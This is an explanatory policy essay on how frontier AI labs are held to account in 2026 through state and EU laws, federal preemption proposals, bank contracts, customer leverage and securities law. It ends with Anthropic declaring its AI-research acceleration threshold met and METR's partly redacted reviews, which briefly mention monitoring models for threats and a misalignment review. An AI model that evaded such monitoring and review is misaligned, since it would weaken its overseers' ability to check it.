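On paper, the frontier laws apply whoever a lab's customers are, but enforcing them requires someone to find out when a lab breaks them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

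Outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework. No lawsuit under SB 53 is known to have followed, but the accusation shows that a complaint can come from specialists who read the documents, even if no consumer has been injured.

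New York is slowly building a dedicated regulator. The RAISE Act puts an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, and makes the large developers pay for it (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). That may help with business AI, since one department will deal with both the lab and some of its largest customers. Spangler (2026) reported the office's first full-time hire on 21 September, about 100 days before the law takes effect (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration site on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce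 RAISE Act*, 2026).

Of the three laws, only the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a routine check. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and its payment can't depend on the result. But the lab chooses the auditor, the state receives a redacted report, and the audit covers whether the lab kept its promises, not whether its model is safe.

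European regulators have the strongest powers. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and order a provider to withdraw it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, by up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of its 2025 revenue would be about $138 million. The office has had these powers for only four months, and no fine is publicly known.

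The Act also lets companies that build products on a model complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, and independent experts can send the office alerts. None of the other laws gives business customers as direct a way to warn regulators. But customers may not use it. A software company that depends on a lab for its main product may prefer to negotiate quietly, and its contract may limit what it can reveal.

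American law gives business users less support in reporting problems. Members of the public can report critical incidents to the states, but someone at a bank is unlikely to know that a fault meets the narrow definition of one. California and Illinois have special whistleblower protections, but only for developers' own staff who deal with critical risks. An engineer at a bank who found a problem with the model would have to rely on general employment law for protection.

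Consumers have better ways to raise an alarm than people affected by a business's use of AI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI after reading their son's conversations with ChatGPT. The next month the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Raine's parents had transcripts and knew which company made the chatbot, but a patient whose insurer used a model to refuse treatment may have neither advantage.

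Even when a lab reports an incident, the public may hear little about it. All three states exempt these reports from their public records laws but promise anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could share the confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help officials compare one lab's incidents across states, but voters still could not see the reports or react to them.

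### What Congress might change

Federal law on frontier models was still unsettled in December 2026. The most detailed proposal before Congress is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes duties much like those in state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish frameworks covering catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft would also establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law, whereas the administration can now reshape it at will (Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026)).

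In exchange, the bill would preempt, or override, some state laws. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but they could still regulate how people use and deploy them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this wording could override all three state frontier laws. Trahan's office had already said that the laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

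The draft's main duties don't depend on the type of customer, but the line between development and use would affect who regulates what. States would probably keep their chatbot laws and their rules on how insurers use AI, but they would lose the power to set stricter rules for the underlying models. A lab that sold only through an API would then have few duties under state law beyond general ones, because state rules would mostly apply to its customers.

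The White House wants a similar division. Its framework would let states keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, but would bar them from regulating AI development, which it considers "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). A fair argument for this is that a model trained in one state works the same way in all 50, and three nearly identical laws already require three sets of reports. But Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn today's minimum into a maximum and Congress has a poor record of passing technology laws.

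The Institute for Law & AI takes a position between them. It calls the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework and contrasts it with the unexplained June order that took Fable 5 offline. But the Institute argues that Congress should not pass the draft as written, and prefers narrower preemption with somewhat stronger federal powers.

A proposed Senate bill would apply to the AI models with the most advanced capabilities, so a lab could not escape it by changing its customers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision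 in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

The senators had published no text by mid-September, and much depends on how they define a release. Under the broad state definition, giving a model to one outside customer counts as a release. A federal definition based on general availability would leave out the restricted sales that labs use for their most dangerous models, and perhaps all classified supply too. Anthropic, for instance, never put Mythos Preview on general sale.

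The Senate's timetable gives some support to the argument that consumer issues come first. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, canceled a session on the bill before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. A bill letting victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make them passed the Senate in January, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026). These are only two instances, and a bill on deepfakes is much easier to write than one on frontier models.

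Any bill the current Congress has not passed lapses when the Congress elected in November takes office on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. A federal bill with preemption passed after that would replace duties the labs had already begun to carry out, and state officials would have offices, fees and staff to defend.

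## What business customers and investors check

Buyers can negotiate contracts that require more of a lab than the law does. A bank that spends millions of dollars a year on a lab's models has lawyers and security engineers to examine the deal, and few chatbot users do. The bank can put pressure on the lab without waiting for a scandal or an election, though it has little reason to unless the lab's failures cost it money.

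### What a bank asks for before signing

In June 2023 the US banking regulators issued joint guidance on suppliers, which would apply to a bank using a supplier's model to answer customers' questions and help decide on loans. It advises banks to look into a supplier's finances, experience and security, negotiate a suitable contract, keep monitoring the supplier and plan how they would end the arrangement. The guidance is not binding, but bank examiners look at how well banks manage their suppliers.

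The regulators suggested contract terms covering performance, the bank's data, disruptions, customers' complaints, and the bank's right to audit the supplier and make it fix problems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act is stricter. It requires contracts for a bank's important functions to give the bank and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. It also brings critical suppliers under supervision.

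Most buyers read a report by outside auditors instead of sending their own inspectors to a lab. The auditors test the lab's security controls, such as limits on who can reach customers' data and procedures for responding to an intrusion. Buyers can learn from the report whether the lab guards its systems, but not whether its model gives good answers or would help a stranger break into a hospital's computers.

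Anthropic's 2025 standard commercial terms suggest where negotiations start. Anthropic promised not to train its models on a customer's content. It also promised to cover a customer's legal losses (an indemnity) if someone sued the customer because the model's output infringed a copyright. But it did not promise accurate answers, and it limited most of its liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. A bank that paid $2.2 million a year, the average for Anthropic's large accounts, and lost $50 million through a faulty model could recover about $2.2 million. So the bank has a strong reason to test the model before relying on it, and Anthropic has less reason than the bank to prevent the loss.

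Large buyers also negotiate uptime, the share of time the service must work. A promise of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and 99.5% allows 3.6 hours. The usual remedy is a credit on a later bill, which may be far less than a bank loses when an outage stops its call center. The 2023 guidance acknowledged that some banks have little bargaining power and suggested they negotiate as a group.

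Some of the buyers' demands make misuse harder to catch. Many companies want a lab to delete their prompts at once so that the lab can't leak them later. But a lab needs to examine prompts to find out whether someone is using its model to plan an attack. In 2026 Anthropic began insisting on keeping and reviewing some data from customers of its most capable models, even those who bought through a cloud company.

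### Which harms have a paying party

The table sets common contract terms beside the harms a model could cause.

| Harm | Who suffers first | Does a paying customer have reason to press the lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of the buyer's data | Buyer | Yes, through security audits and confidentiality terms |
| Outage | Buyer | Yes, through uptime terms |
| Errors in the buyer's own work | Buyer | Yes, though standard terms leave most of the loss with the buyer |
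| Copyright claim over the model's output | Buyer | Yes, through the indemnity |
| Wrong decision about a borrower or patient | Borrower or patient | Only if the law or bad publicity makes the buyer pay |
| Another customer's fraud or hacking | The victims | Very little, unless the buyer is a likely target |
| Job losses | Workers | No, since the buyer may want the model in order to employ fewer people |
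| Failure of a model that the lab uses only internally | The lab, and possibly the public | Almost none, since no customer has bought it |

A law can give business customers a reason to check for harms that would otherwise fall only on other people. The 2023 guidance for American banks states that hiring a supplier does not relieve them of their legal duties, including consumer protection. If a model rejects loan applicants because of their race, the bank faces the penalty, so it will want evidence from the lab that this won't happen. An insurer that faces no penalty for wrongly refusing a claim has much less reason to ask for such evidence. Regulators can therefore put pressure on a lab by making its customers liable, without regulating the lab itself.

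Misuse is harder for business customers to check, because the victim may have no connection with any honest customer. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed. A missing filter doesn't block any requests, so ordinary business customers had no way to notice the gap and no reason to complain. Anthropic also has a financial reason to be lenient with paying customers, since rule-breakers supplied an estimated 5–7% of its revenue.

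### What customers complained about in 2026

Business customers' most common complaint in 2026 was cost. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. Sam Altman called concern over costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations have already cut back on Claude Code because of the bills.

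A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. This story deserves caution because it is secondhand and the sum would be about 13% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter.

In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a different complaint. He warned that companies using models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's were "paying twice", once for the model's work and again by handing over what makes it useful (Nolan, 2026, *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*). When an employee corrects a model's mistake, for example, the correction contains some of the company's expertise, and Nadella fears that the lab could use it to compete with the company. He also objected that labs train on the open internet but restrict their customers from training on the labs' models.

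Palantir sells data software to companies and governments. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said on CNBC that chief executives had told him privately they were getting "no value" from AI tools, according to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs*.

Nadella and Karp lead companies that compete with the labs. Nadella recommended that businesses build private learning environments in the cloud and add software that lets them switch between models, and Microsoft sells both. Palantir wants to be the platform on which organizations use AI, whichever lab's model they choose. But their interests are mixed, because Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Palantir works with the labs.

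Standard contracts rule out only some of the ways a lab can learn from a customer. The big labs promise business customers not to train on their content by default, and there is no public evidence that they break this promise. OpenAI stopped training on API customers' data by default in March 2023, so customers have won better data terms before. But labs also send their own engineers to work inside large companies. The engineers learn which tasks matter there and how experts judge the results, and who owns the tests they build depends on the contract.

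A lab can also hurt a customer by restricting its access to models. In 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude while OpenAI was negotiating to buy the startup. Windsurf's coding tool depended on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic was selling a coding tool of its own.

Customers would gain from winning any of these disputes, and competition might too, but people outside the deal would gain little. When Karp mentioned danger, he was objecting to labs calling their models "dangerous for everyone" without making clear how they would protect customers' intellectual property. That was a fair objection to raise with a supplier, but it concerned customers' safety rather than everyone's.

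### Can buyers leave?

A buyer has more influence over a lab if it can switch to another supplier. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited by Axios, which suggests that many companies are willing to change or add suppliers. Nolan reports that models with downloadable weights, which a company can run on its own computers, made up 29% of the traffic that the software company Vercel routes to AI models. The government's restrictions on Fable 5 in June gave companies another reason to have a second supplier.

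For narrow tasks, switching away from a frontier lab's model can even improve the results. In June the hedge fund Bridgewater published a comparison of models on six kinds of document analysis. The best frontier models scored below 80%, even with instructions written by the fund's experts. A downloadable Chinese model that Bridgewater trained further on its experts' examples scored 84.7% at about one-fourteenth of the running cost. The comparison covered only one firm and a few tasks, and general-purpose agents are harder to replace.

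So far, customers have complained about cost but stayed. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, reports from Anthropic's filing that the company's net revenue retention was about 900%. This means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, after counting those who left or cut back. The figure comes from a period of extraordinary growth and could fall quickly if complaints about cost turn into cancellations.

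Anthropic's five largest customers have some leverage because they supply about a quarter of its revenue. If one of them demanded better security, Anthropic would probably provide it. An average large account supplies about 0.006%, so it mostly has to accept the standard terms or choose another lab. It benefits when a bigger customer wins an improvement that Anthropic then gives everyone, as can happen with security, but not when that customer gets a lower price for itself.

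Customers who switch AI models put pressure on labs mainly to lower prices, and switching can weaken oversight. A company that moves from Claude to a model on its own servers pays less and keeps its data there too. But no lab can then check the company's prompts for misuse or withdraw the model after discovering a fault. If enough customers make this move, a lab that spends heavily on safeguards will find it harder to compete.

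### What a stock market listing adds

Investors can lose money on harms that no customer cares about, because a disaster anywhere could lower the value of their shares. American law also gives investors a right to information that customers lack. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company's registration statement contained a significant falsehood or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they can show that they investigated properly.

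Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If investors learned of a serious falsehood and the shares fell 10% below the offering price as a result, the buyers would lose about $8.1 billion. The largest penalty for a violation of California's frontier AI law is $1 million. A securities lawyer paid a share of the damages therefore has a strong reason to compare what Anthropic wrote with what it knew.

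The liability continues after the listing, because the company must publish quarterly and annual reports. Investors who sue over these reports usually have to prove intent or recklessness, which is harder. OpenAI has no listed shares, so it doesn't have to publish such reports, though it can also be liable for defrauding its investors. Alphabet must publish them, but it is so large that a problem at Google DeepMind might not affect its share price enough to require disclosure.

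Securities law only requires companies to tell investors what could affect the value of their investment. A company can comply by warning of a danger and changing nothing. Huxiu counts nine risk warnings about safety in Anthropic's filing, six of them about AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks and models that improve themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission did not certify that these warnings were complete, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the commission has not judged the document's accuracy.

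Anthropic's public shareholders also have little power to change what the company does, though they can sell their shares or sue. One share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic designed this structure partly to protect its mission from shareholders who might want profit above all, but it limits shareholders who want more caution just as much.

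Most investors probably don't want more caution. Mowshowitz thinks automating AI research is central to Anthropic's business plan, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Investors who bought shares on these terms would probably object more to a six-month pause than to a thin safety report.

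### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety policy the company wrote for itself, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in its pace of progress, so that one year brings what would otherwise have taken two, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the gain.

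Customers would not normally ask about this threshold, because it concerns models used inside the lab, including ones that nobody outside can buy, and because a faster lab gives them better products. But a lab that improves its models twice as fast has less time to find their faults, and regulators have less time to respond.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined the question at Anthropic's invitation. It used internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and interviewed staff, but did not try the unreleased models itself. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though labs give it access and free use of their models.

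| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 14 August | In a risk report, Anthropic estimates that AI is speeding up its research by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | In its first public share filing, Anthropic warns that it might recognize a major acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | In an amendment, Anthropic admits that this has already happened in the past, and adds that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
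| 5 November | METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its new model, Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, but calls the judgment uncertain |
| 10 November | In a second amendment, Anthropic declares the threshold met |

Anthropic based the November declaration on its overall rate of progress and on models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." The declaration could therefore be consistent with the judgment about Mythos 5.2 a day earlier. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the successive versions of the securities filing and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of the declaration from the filing.

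Securities law could also explain why October's warning about what might happen became an admission in November that it had happened. In 2023 an appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as only a possibility when Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. Anthropic's lawyers would have known the case. The commission's staff also comment on drafts, and they may have asked for the change.

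METR's criticism of the August report is a good test of what a company tells the public when no such liability applies. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. Anthropic publicly described AI's contribution as not yet a factor of two, but its private central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally true, but "about two" would have been more informative.

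In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had crossed it by early November.

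METR's own estimate was also uncertain. Brinsa reports that METR's staff would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions. The staff's subjective judgment was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October.

Outsiders can't narrow these ranges because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The removed material included forecasts for future models, which matter a great deal because the declaration rests on expectations. Anthropic's share filing doesn't specify which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, either.

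METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It had weaker terms for an earlier review of another part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Reviews of this kind can still change what a company publishes. After METR criticized the support for a conclusion in the February risk report, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026).

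The declaration had few immediate consequences. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to watch for threats from staff and models, and strengthen its security and testing. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic won't commit to following them on its own. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

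Investors did not seem alarmed by the declaration. Eight days later, on 18 November, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). A day earlier it had expected a price between $70 and $78. Many things affect a share price, but investors can easily see news that research is speeding up as a reason to buy.

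Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, Brinsa reports. He said competitors could use the confidential information to speed up their own research. METR recorded this explanation without endorsing it, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Shareholders would lose money if rivals learned the redacted details, so they have a reason to prefer the redactions.
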